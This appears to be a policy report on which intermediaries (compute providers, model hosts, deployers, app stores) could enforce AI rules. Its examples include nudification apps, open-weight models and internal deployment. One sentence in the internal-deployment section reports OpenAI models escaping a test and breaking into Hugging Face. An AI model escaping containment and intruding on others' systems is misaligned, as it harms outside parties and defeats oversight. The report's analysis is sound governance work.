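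404 Media traced its 5,000 or so copies with help from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich who had a list of at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted. Roughly one in ten had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face. This is a better estimate than the one in seven implied by the Oxford count, which covered fewer models. It is still a poor guide to how much the models are used, because people can keep using a popular model if just one copy survives.

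The ban probably reduced casual use, since people now had to know about the archive website. But it also made the files harder to recognise. Searching names and descriptions, as the Oxford researchers had done, would no longer work. The Zurich list included each deleted file's hash, so Hugging Face could have used the hashes to block exact copies automatically.

To serve both payment companies and its adult users, Civitai announced a separate site in October 2025 with card payments and no adult content, while its main site continued to generate adult images in exchange for a different version of its currency (Civitai, 2025). Payment companies can therefore change what a commercial site sells very quickly, but they have much less control over files that people share for free.

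### What the EU bans

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, or around 270,000 a day. In March the European Parliament added a ban on the tools themselves to its proposed changes to the AI Act, according to 444.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that it covers systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person who has not consented. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes whom the ban binds:

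| Who | What they may not do |
|---|---|
| Provider of a purpose-built tool | Put a system on the EU market, or into service, that it intends for making such material |
| Provider of any other tool | Do the same with a system for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards |
| Deployer | Use any system for the purpose of making such material |

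Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also respond when people find ways around the safeguards. The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted by 444, thinks the ban could therefore cover ordinary image generators with weak safeguards.

Unlike Google's store policy, the ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly dressed people if their intimate parts stay hidden. The milder versions of DreamFace and RemakeFace may therefore be legal in the EU even if, as the Tech Transparency Project argues, they break Google's rules.

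App stores, payment processors and search engines are not normally providers or deployers of the apps they help to sell, so the ban does not bind them directly. The same is probably true of a host that only stores someone else's model. It is also uncertain when a file of weights alone counts as an AI system. A site that runs its own image generator, as Civitai does, would be a provider if it offered the service in the EU. The ban also does not cover most private users, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so dealing with them is left to criminal law.

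The European Commission is using the Digital Services Act to reach the largest distribution channels. On the first day of the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they assess the risks of nudification apps and prevent people from downloading illegal ones (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). These services are large enough for the Act's stricter duties to apply.

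A provider or deployer that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Such a fine could deter a large company, but many apps in the American audits came from developers who listed only a name and a distant address. The ban is useful against those developers because a store can no longer treat their apps as merely breaching its own policy. A store that knows an app is illegal and keeps offering it risks liability under the Digital Services Act.

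### British, American and Chinese rules

In December 2025 the UK government announced plans to outlaw the creation and distribution of nudification tools. Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* notes that making non-consensual deepfake images was already a crime. The regulator Ofcom had also acted indirectly against one tool, fining the company behind Undress.cc £50,000 for failing to keep children away from adult content, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. The company blocked British users soon after the investigation opened, but the block did not stop people abroad from uploading pictures of British victims.

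The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act deals with the images rather than the tools that make them, and a nudification app that sends its pictures only to the person who asked for them has nothing to remove.

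China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require app stores to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI. If an app does, the store must check the developer's documents on how it labels that content.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

Italy's ban on DeepSeek's app began as a privacy case and left the model's weights free to download. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the company which personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app soon disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and on 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

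Leaving the weights in circulation was not necessarily a failure for a privacy regulator, because running DeepSeek's R1 model on one's own computer sends the company no data. People in Italy could also use R1 through another company's inference service, so removing the app would have achieved almost nothing if the authority had been worried about what the model could do.

### Products that depend on these channels

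Distribution channels have most control over products that strangers find online and pay for in small amounts.

| Product | Channels it needs | Likely effect if they all refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid phone app | App store, adverts, search | Loses most new users and income |
| Paid website | Card payments, adverts, search | Loses many users, but can take cryptocurrency |
| Free model files | Perhaps search | Small, because users can share links |
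| Business software | Few, since sales staff find customers and send invoices | Small |
| Model on a user's own computer | None after the download | None |

App stores, payment processors and search engines are useful against nudification because much of the harm comes from people with no technical skill who use the first app they find. A skilled criminal who wants a model for writing malware can download one for free without dealing with an app store or payment processor. A company that sells hiring software to employers doesn't need an app store either, and the bank that processes its payments can't tell whether the software is biased.

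### Appeals against private decisions

Civitai's experience also supports the objection that relying on distribution channels would let private companies decide which lawful products reach the public. Payment companies have used this power well beyond deepfakes. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticises their pressure on Itch.io, a site for independent games. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses reported being banned by the payment company Stripe. The association complained in 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* that Stripe was profiting from AI platforms that exploited the same workers' images.

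The association has an interest in the matter, but its complaint points to a real weakness. A processor can refuse a lawful business and accept a harmful one without explaining either decision. A statute with a definition as narrow as the EU's would at least specify which products companies must refuse, so they would have less excuse for banning Indiana Jones.

The Digital Services Act provides remedies against wrongful removals by platforms. All but the smallest platforms must give reasons for a decision and give users at least six months to challenge it free of charge, and they may not let software alone decide the challenge. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court. The Take It Down Act provides no comparable appeal for someone whose lawful picture a website removes.

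Payment processors fall outside the European appeal rules because they do not host content. A legislature could require them to give written reasons, a month's notice except in emergencies, and access to an independent review. The law would have to let processors drop customers for ordinary commercial reasons such as fraud. The review would also need to be quick. Civitai could survive for months without card payments, but a smaller company might close before it won its appeal.

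These protections would probably do little to slow action against the worst products. Several developers in the Tech Transparency Project's audits gave email addresses that didn't work, and they seem unlikely to argue their case before a reviewer. But the Polish developer of a dress-up app admitted that the app could produce nudes and released a corrected Android version. A short notice period would give a developer like that time to fix its app, and the store could hide it from search results in the meantime.

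## Which cases each layer catches

Compute providers, model hosts, deployers and distribution channels encounter AI models at different times, and some models never reach any of them. Five cases show which of these companies could intervene and when.

### A new firm trains a large model on rented chips

Suppose a start-up that no regulator has heard of rents about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, enough to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its compute provider knows the size of the order before training begins and can ask who owns the firm and what it is building. If a law made the provider pass the answers to a regulator, the start-up would be on the regulator's list of developers months before it had a model to release. The provider could also end the rental.

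The other intermediaries have nothing to examine yet. A host receives a file only if the start-up publishes the weights, and deployers and app stores become involved only when there is a finished model to use or sell.

The start-up could avoid placing one large order by spreading the training across many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes cloud companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), large data centres are easy to track even when dedicated cables join several of them. Thousands of small contributors would be much harder to track, because those renting chips would look like ordinary small customers and those using their own machines would not appear in any provider's records.

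Training runs over the internet are still far smaller than those for leading models. At the end of 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the leading models. They had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough computers to catch up this decade. *Covenant-72B* (2026) has since described a larger run, which produced a 72-billion-parameter model and let anyone contribute without approval.

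These projects could reach a fixed threshold much sooner than they catch up with the leading developers. Epoch AI put the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second. If the network could maintain that speed, it would reach the EU threshold in

10^25 / (9 × 10^17) = 1.1 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 129 days. Still, a project that recruits strangers online can hardly keep itself secret, and most of these projects publish their weights. A regulator could probably find them through their own announcements or through a model host, though it might struggle to find anyone with the power to stop the run.

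### A domestic company sells a service built on a foreign open model

An American company might sell a coding assistant built on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers have been paying Anthropic for. They claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work when it came out in early 2025. That may be an exaggeration, but companies now have a stronger reason to build products on open models than they did then.

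Rules for developers have little effect here. The American government has limited power over Z.ai, and New York's law does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses someone else's model. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

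The company that sells the assistant can do the most, because it knows which model it uses and can test that model, filter requests, keep logs or switch models. In the EU, it might take on the developer's duties if Z.ai's licence excluded that market. An app store or payment processor could refuse the product, but would probably not know which model it uses. Hugging Face could remove GLM-5.3 from its site, but the company would still have its copy.

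Open weights also let governments test a model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the earlier GLM-5.2 after its release. It concluded that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at the time, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. A legislature could require companies to consider such assessments before building a product on a model. Tests done after release come too late to keep the weights out of circulation, but they can still affect which models legitimate businesses use.

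### An unknown person modifies an open model and uploads it

A compute provider is unlikely to notice someone removing an open model's safeguards, because a $1,400 rental of eight chips looks like thousands of other small orders.

The model host has the best chance to intervene, because it receives the finished file before the public does. It can compare the weights with those of known models, run test requests and hold back the file while a person reviews the results. Once the file is public, the host needs to act quickly, because if 20 people download the model every hour and removal takes two days, 960 people will already have copies.

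A deployer is involved only if it uses the modified model, and a distribution channel is involved only if someone sells a product based on it. Neither layer would catch a file that people exchange for free.

Companies that could not prevent the upload may still help identify the uploader. The host has a record of the account, and the compute provider may have a payment card number and an IP address. If police suspected someone, they could check whether that person had rented chips shortly before the file appeared. This is a reason to require compute providers to keep modest records even of orders too small to justify a report to the government.

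### Someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine

After a download, the user may not need any company's help. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used four benchmarks:

- GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions;
- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning;
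- an intelligence index from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests;
- LMArena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer.

The table uses Epoch AI's figures to compare a small model from Alibaba with two leading closed models from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 30B, July 2025 (fits on one gaming card) | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 71 | 75 | 85 |
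| MMLU-Pro | 81 | 84 | 87 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 53 | 52 | 69 |
| LMArena | 1,382 | 1,398 | 1,461 |

The small model came close to o1 on all four measures within eight months, but it was well behind GPT-5, which came out the following week. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. One participant in the forum discussion *How far behind are open models* still sometimes chose a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model over Claude Opus 4.6 for programming. The Qwen model automated a lot of boring work but needed close supervision.

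In late November 2026, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, included no newer estimate for gaming cards. More recent comparisons cover open models of any size, including those too large for a home computer.

| Comparison | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models on one gaming card, four benchmarks (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
| Open models of any size, general capabilities (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
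| Open models of any size, cyber capabilities (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open models of any size, cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so the lag in cyber capabilities seems to have shortened. All the 2026 estimates are longer than the two and a half months Hugging Face has claimed.

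The largest open models still need servers because of the memory their weights take up:

memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

The Qwen model in the first table has about 31 billion parameters, so its weights take up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Compressing them to 4 bits loses some quality but reduces the total to about 15.5 gigabytes, which fits on an RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits, more than ten of these cards can hold.

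Someone who wants to use a model of that size will usually rent a server or use an inference service, which gives those providers some control until a smaller model has the same abilities. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called his estimate conservative. In AISI's narrow cyber tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. If Osman is right, that level of cyber ability would take almost two years to get from a leading closed model to a home computer, about twice as long as the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate.

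Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) expects any frontier capability to become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That may be too soon for long, complicated tasks, on which small models do worse than their benchmark scores suggest. But even a two-year delay would only postpone the problem. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no compute provider has a customer to check, the host can't recall the file, and the user doesn't need an app store or a payment processor. The user is also the model's deployer, and a criminal will not comply with a duty to report misuse.

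### A company never releases its model

A well-funded laboratory could train a model in its own data centre and use it only to speed up its own research. The laboratory would then be its own compute provider and deployer. It would have no reason to upload the model to a host or sell it through an app store, so no independent intermediary would be involved.

Developer rules are the only direct tool in this case, because the developer is the only organisation a regulator can ask about the model. A chip manufacturer's records might show that the laboratory has thousands of chips, and a meter on the power supply might show that it is training something. Neither would show what the model can do or what it is working on.

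Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why an internal system can carry more risk than a public product. Employees sometimes use versions of a model that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change the company's code or start new training runs. Internal systems also don't get the complaints, press reports and outside tests that a public product attracts. A model can also harm outsiders before its developer releases it, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face.

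| Law | What the regulator learns about internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model depend on putting it on the market |
| California SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter and incident reports within 15 days | No register of developers |
| New York RAISE Act | The same summaries and incident reports within 72 hours | The register names developers, not their internal models |
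| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Code, data and weights on request | Its ban on deploying a model without complying covers only outside release |

California and New York also require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer could move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily without ever deciding that its use had become extensive. It could also keep training the model after each quarterly summary. The summaries omit the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for either state to verify them.

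The revenue test creates another gap. A laboratory that never sells access to its models may earn too little to have to send the summaries, so the companies that keep their models most private could have the lightest duties.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safety measures are in place and who is responsible for them. A regulator would still need to check these disclosures. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Whistleblower protections would also help. California has them for some employees, but New York's law does not include them.

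### What each layer could see and stop

The table assumes that each company looks at the information available to it and is willing to act. "Deployer" includes inference services.

| Case | Compute provider | Model host | Deployer | Distribution channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New firm trains on rented chips | Sees a very large order and can end it | Sees nothing before release | Sees nothing before release | Sees nothing before launch |
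| Company sells a service built on a foreign open model | Sees an ordinary customer and can close the account | Sees the file and can stop new downloads | Sees the model and its use, and can restrict or replace it | Sees the product and can refuse it |
| Unknown person modifies a model and uploads it | Sees a small order, with no reason to refuse it | Sees the file and can block it before others download it | Sees the model only if it adopts it, and can reject it | Sees something only if someone sells a product |
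| Someone runs a downloaded model at home | Sees nothing | May have a record of the download, but can't recall the file | No independent deployer | Sees nothing |
| Company never releases its model | No independent provider | Sees nothing | No independent deployer | Sees nothing |

### Why the layers do not add up

A government might hope that several imperfect duties together would stop nearly everything. Suppose three intermediaries each catch half of all harmful uses. If their misses were independent, so that a miss by one made a miss by another no more likely, the share that at least one of them caught would be

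1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875, or 87.5%.

But all three miss a model on a private machine. Suppose 40 out of 100 harmful uses happen this way. To catch 50 of the 100, each intermediary must catch 50 of the 60 that it has any chance to notice, and so misses one in six. If their misses are independent among those 60 uses, together they catch

60 × (1 − (1/6)^3) ≈ 59.7.

The total is about 60% rather than 87.5%. Adding more intermediaries could not raise it above 60%, because the other 40 uses never pass through any of them. If all three caught the same 50 uses, the total would be 50%.

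Several intermediaries can also miss the same use even when each has a chance to notice it. A person with a convincing false identity may deceive both a compute provider and a model host. If the host and an inference service rely on the same list of banned files, both will miss a model that is not on it. Regulators could reduce this overlap by having companies use different kinds of evidence, such as payment records at one company and tests of the model at another.

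Stricter checks elsewhere would push some people towards their own hardware, raising the share of harmful uses that happen on private machines. That share also depends on which models people can download. If a host blocks a dangerous model on the first day, fewer people will have a copy to run at home a year later. A duty on hosts can therefore reduce future private misuse, though it does nothing about copies already in circulation.

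### Checks at the point of harm

When no intermediary can see the model, a government can still try to stop what its user does next. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus needs biological material, and someone who wants to break into a computer needs a weakness in its software. Controlling access to the material or fixing the weakness works whether the person used a closed model, a modified open one or no AI at all.

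Checks at the point of harm can also stop harmful uses on private machines, which more duties on intermediaries cannot. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 harmful uses happened on private machines. If a check stopped half of those, the total stopped would rise from about 60 to about 80. The gain would be smaller if the people who avoid detection online are also the most skilled at avoiding it elsewhere.

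**DNA synthesis screening** is a check on orders for artificial genetic material. A supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verifies who the customer is. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that turns this from a voluntary practice into a condition of federal research funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which have to:

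- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA;
- use a screening system that the US standards agency NIST has verified;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

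Its largest gap is that it does not bind privately funded buyers, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to pay for the materials with a federal grant. Suppliers may choose to screen every customer, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers the whole American market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread because foreign suppliers want access to American buyers.

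Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on a report in *Science*, raise further problems. Kevin Esvelt of MIT supports the policy but thinks its minimum sequence length leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover machines already in use or other ways of altering a pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part in time. NIST is supposed to test suppliers by trying to get past their screening, which should give a better idea of how many dangerous orders they would catch.

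**Faster software patching** removes weaknesses that an attacker could use. Open models lag the best closed ones by several months, so software companies can use closed models to find flaws before attackers have an open model with the same skill. Once users install a fix, it protects them against that flaw whichever model an attacker has.

Recent evidence shows that the delay before users install a security fix matters a lot. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code, including security fixes, before the finished update reaches users. In an October 2026 experiment, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. The model did not have to discover the flaws because the published fixes showed where they were.

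The experiment covered only one browser and did not show how many users a real attacker could have reached, but it suggests that patching works poorly when a fix becomes public before people can install it. Developers could keep the details private until the update is ready, and automatic updates would shorten the remaining delay. This is easier for a browser than for hospital equipment, which may need testing before anyone can change its software. According to The Next Web, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face defends open models by arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic of open releases calls that overstated and says attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

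**Ordinary criminal law** applies to fraud, hacking and threats whatever tools the offender used. It can also cover fake sexual images made on a home computer, if making or sharing them is a crime. A victim can report an image without knowing which model produced it.

Police still have to identify the offender, who may be abroad. Records from a model host or compute provider might help if the offender used one earlier. Criminal law may deter someone who expects to be caught, but prosecution mostly comes after the harm, which would be too late for the victims of a pandemic or an attack on a power grid.

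## When to move duties from developers to intermediaries

A government with a short, accurate list of developers has little reason to make every data centre and model host enforce its rules. If it can no longer keep such a list, it will need to give intermediaries those duties quickly and may have none ready. Military planners face a similar problem when they decide how much to spend preparing for a change that may never come.

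### Planning around an assumption

**Assumption-based planning** is a method that researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. Find the assumptions that would force a significant change of plan if they were false.
2. Identify plausible events that could make them fail within the planning period.
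3. Choose **signposts**, which are observable events or values showing that an assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which usually try to keep an assumption true.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

One example is the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. Shell's planners realised that prices could collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved and European countries stopped limiting the Soviet share of their gas market. They watched for potential Soviet reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev. To hedge, Shell cut the platform's cost and avoided buying oil fields at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

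One success doesn't prove that the method works, and Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term trial could. The method is useful in practice because it makes planners write down what they take for granted. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's later book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

### What it would mean for the list to fail

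The rules for AI developers assume that the developers who matter are few and identifiable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this was reasonable when better models came mainly from larger training runs, because developers needed huge amounts of chips and energy, and regulators could find them by tracking those resources.

A regulator needs to decide in advance what would count as failure, or it can always argue that the list still works. The assumption would fail if any of these happened:

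- **Too many developers:** more than 100 meet the test, so the regulator can't examine each of them properly.
- **Developers out of reach:** one that the government can't identify or give orders to releases a model with an ability that the government has already judged too dangerous for general release.
- **Harm from elsewhere:** models from unlisted developers cause at least a quarter of serious incidents.

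The figures of 100 and a quarter are judgements, and a small AI office might choose lower ones.

The number of developers is still well below 100. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and they come from 12 developers. That is an average of 2.75 models per developer, compared with the five suggested by Epoch's benchmark scores. At 2.75 models per developer, Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 would mean 60 developers, and their upper figure of 306 would mean 111. The list of developers could therefore become too long this decade, but this is unlikely.

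A developer beyond the government's reach may become a problem sooner than developers too numerous to list. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by an average of six to seven months. If that average held for Mythos, an open model would match it around the turn of the year. The open model's developer might well be a famous Chinese company, which the American government could identify but could not compel to withdraw the files.

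### Four premises for moving duties

The argument for moving duties to intermediaries has four premises:

1. There are too many developers to supervise.
2. There are fewer intermediaries, and this will remain true.
3. Intermediaries can see enough to enforce the rules.
4. Their duties would cost less than the harm they prevent.

The count of 12 developers suggests that premise 1 is false today. The other three vary by type of intermediary.

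| Intermediary | Fewer than developers? | Sees enough? | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | The largest are, but small ones are numerous | Yes for large training runs, no for fine-tunes | Probably, if limited to large customers |
| Model host | Yes, though new sites can open easily | Yes for known or labelled files, rarely for others | Probably for risky groups, doubtful for every file |
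| Inference service | Uncertain | Yes, if it may examine prompts and outputs | Depends on privacy and false alarms |
| Deployer | No | Sees the use, but not inside the model | Probably for important decisions only |
| Distribution channel | Yes for app stores and card payments | Sees the product, but seldom the model | Probably for nudification, doubtful for most other harms |

Premise 2 clearly fails for deployers, since more than 18,000 organisations were using a single Microsoft service by the end of 2023. Their number also affects premise 4. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules on use can cost more than rules on developers because they cover so many more people. It cites a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed to assess the platform's algorithm. Colorado's replacement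 law imposes narrower duties, but they still apply to companies in many industries.

Model hosts come closest to meeting premises 2 to 4, and some duties on them don't depend on premise 1. An anonymous person who removes an open model's safeguards was never on the list of developers, so the length of the list makes no difference. The same is true of the people who made the deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Governments can justify requiring hosts to remove such files by pointing to the harm the files already cause.

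Even if all four premises were true, they would justify ending developers' duties only if intermediaries could also do whatever developers now do. Intermediaries can't do this when a company trains a model and keeps it for internal use, because no independent intermediary handles the model.

### Keeping the list short

A legislature worried about premise 1 could change the threshold before moving duties to intermediaries. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, suggests covering models whose training runs are within a factor of ten of the largest at any given time. This would concentrate a regulator's limited staff on the models most likely to have abilities nobody has studied.

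The list would probably stay short, but forecasts vary. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts 11 notable models in this compute range in 2030 if past trends continue. Its forecast falls to three if investment stalls and only one or two developers keep up, and rises to 56 if AI becomes very profitable and investment spreads widely.

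Older models would leave the list while people were still using them. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's main scenario, a model that was once the largest falls a factor of ten behind after

ln 10 / ln 4.6 ≈ 1.5 years.

An older model dropped from the list would be no less dangerous, and perhaps easier to misuse once more people knew how to get past its safeguards. A regulator could keep older models on the list, but then the list would grow again.

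Setting the threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. If a developer understated the largest run, the threshold would fall for everyone, and a developer with a smaller run might fall below it by understating its own compute.

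The EU's experience suggests that a regulator may be slow to change a threshold even when it has the power to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission could change the threshold without reopening the whole AI Act, and that France and Germany wanted it higher. More than eight months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

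The choice is difficult because there are reasons both to raise the compute threshold and to lower it. A Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that many models were probably above the threshold, but that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would shorten the list but exempt more models like DeepSeek's. A legislature could write a formula into the law to adjust the threshold automatically, but that would account only for growth in compute, not for gains in efficiency.

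A definition by capability would deal with both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Since the best open models are less than a year behind, this definition would cover them too. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the government's testing centre, develop a definition based on the specific abilities that make models dangerous.

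Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to test for one. General benchmarks avoid some of this problem because developers want high scores to attract customers, but a developer that never publishes its scores can't be identified this way.

### Regulating large companies as entities

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating any organisation that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in a calendar year, rather than using models to decide who the law covers. This is **entity-based regulation**, which applies to a company's activities as a whole.

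AI developers can be compared to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because bad management can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one. An AI developer could similarly create a serious risk by failing to protect a secret training method or detect a saboteur on its staff, even if none of its models had changed. Regulators can assess medicines separately, by contrast, because an approved medicine rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its manufacturer does after shipping it.

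An entity test also avoids difficult questions about how to count compute. A compute threshold needs rules for models that generate training data, failed runs that are restarted, and models that may eventually keep learning after release. It can also miss capable models. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP. An entity test based on spending would cover OpenAI whichever of its models turned out to be important, and the company could report new dangers at regular intervals without anyone having to decide what counts as a new model.

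Critics disagree about which feature of a company should determine whether it is regulated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that company-based thresholds could cover large businesses in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. This objection is stronger against a revenue test than against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts only spending on advanced AI. The venture capital firm a16z, which has an interest in lighter rules for start-ups, prefers a revenue test. It points out that several companies may now train one model in stages, which can make a test based on the model's cost hard to apply. A spending test would also miss those companies if each spends less than $1 billion.

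Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that attempts by such well-known firms would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for a Google subsidiary, but less so for unrelated firms working together.

At the earlier estimate of $140 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a company could rent enough chips for seven such runs a year and stay below the $1 billion figure, if it spent little on anything else. A lower figure would cover that company but make the list of developers long again.

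Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They would still regulate the largest developers, whose systems could pose new dangers, but say they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict limits on possessing models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

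A proposal now under consideration in the US executive branch has the same limit. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and the courts. The organisation could write technical rules faster than Congress, but its members would not include anonymous uploaders.

### Adding duties without removing any

The remaining option is to keep the rules for developers and add some for intermediaries. This costs more in total, and a host and a developer might each skip a check, assuming the other is doing it. A law can reduce that risk by giving each a different task. For example, the developer could assess a model before release, and the host could block banned copies afterwards.

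Duties on developers also make duties on intermediaries more effective. A host can't prepare to block open models with a new hacking ability unless it knows the ability exists, and the developer of a closed model will usually know first. If that developer must report what it finds in its internal models, the government may learn of the danger before public release and have more time to warn hosts.

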